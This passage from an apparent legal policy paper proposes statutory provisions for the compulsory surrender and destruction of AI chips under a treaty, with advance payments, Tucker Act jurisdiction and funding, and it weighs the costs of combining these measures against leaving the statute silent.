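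1. **Clear authority.** The law should separately authorize officials to inspect, move, take title to and destroy chips, and should say who gives each order. It should also cover any lower size threshold that the treaty allows. Otherwise owners could bring a claim like the one in *Youngstown*, which payment does not answer.

2. **Removal before valuation.** Owners should have to hand over chips on the date in the order, even if they dispute the price. Federal law already lets the government take title to land by filing a declaration and depositing its estimate with a court. Congress should also let the agency publish its first price schedule without the usual public comment period, which could take up much of the 120 days. The Medicare law told officials to run the program's first three years through guidance, but Hardiman doubted that this wording excused them from taking comments. A chip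 law should excuse them expressly.

3. **An advance that owners can accept without giving up their claims.** The law should set a payment date, such as 30 days after surrender, and state that an owner who takes the money may still sue for more. The Supreme Court had to read that right into the Lever Act, and a chip owner should not have to litigate the point again.

4. **Express jurisdiction.** Congress should give the Court of Federal Claims power to hear every claim for surrendered chips, despite the statutes on treaties, foreign owners and suits pending in two courts. The grant should cover losses caused by international inspectors and by officials who exceed the law while trying to carry it out.

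5. **A statement that the Tucker Act remedy remains.** This would keep the scheme from displacing the Tucker Act, the problem with the raisin law. One sentence would be enough: "Nothing in this Act limits any right to sue under 28 U.S.C. § 1491." The law should add that the duty to surrender survives if a court strikes down the scheme.

6. **Funding.** Advances need a permanent appropriation with no fixed limit, because the Judgment Fund cannot pay them. The payment clause should also leave out the words "subject to the availability of appropriations", which would let a shortage reduce what it promised.

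The law's timing would reduce delay as much as its wording. Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full agreement in stages, which would give Congress time to pass the law and owners time to bring test cases before the 120 days began.

### The case against combining them

The combined statute would cost more at the start. Under a silent statute, the government pays only owners who settle or prove a taking. The combined statute would pay advances to everyone it covered, including owners of relocated clusters who might have won very little in court. If the national bill is roughly $15.6 billion, a 75 percent advance would cost $11.7 billion within months. If a court later found that an owner was overpaid, the government would have to recover the excess, and a startup might have already spent it. Congress could limit this cost by paying large advances only for chips that the government destroys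 or keeps. Owners of relocated clusters could receive their moving costs and a smaller payment for lost use.

Owners might also have to argue about the same chips twice, since under *Monsanto* they would probably have to finish with the claims board before suing. Congress could avoid this by making the board optional. Small owners would probably still use it, because a lab with 24 H100s, worth about $750,000 at 2025 prices, would not want to spend years in court over part of that sum. Large companies would go directly to the Court of Federal Claims, so the board would do little to reduce the most expensive litigation.

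Silence also has merit, since it was enough to preserve the Tucker Act remedy in the railroad case and *Preseault*. A combined statute depends on its drafters getting several technical provisions right. If Congress had to pass a law within days, it would be safer to omit the claims board and price schedule and include only the provisions on authority, jurisdiction and the Tucker Act. Congress could add advance payments later.

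The incentive to hold out for more is harder to remove. An owner who can keep the advance and still sue gives up very little by rejecting the government's final offer. The 1917 law put some pressure on owners by withholding a quarter of the estimate, but that pressure falls hardest on companies short of cash, which are also the most likely to persuade a judge that they need an injunction. Congress could instead pay a bonus to owners who settle. A 5 percent bonus on a $20 million offer would cost $1 million, less than the interest on a $12 million dispute that lasted four years. The bonus would not tempt an owner who expected to win the whole $12 million, but if the government removed the chips before valuing them, it would already have them while that owner held out for more money.
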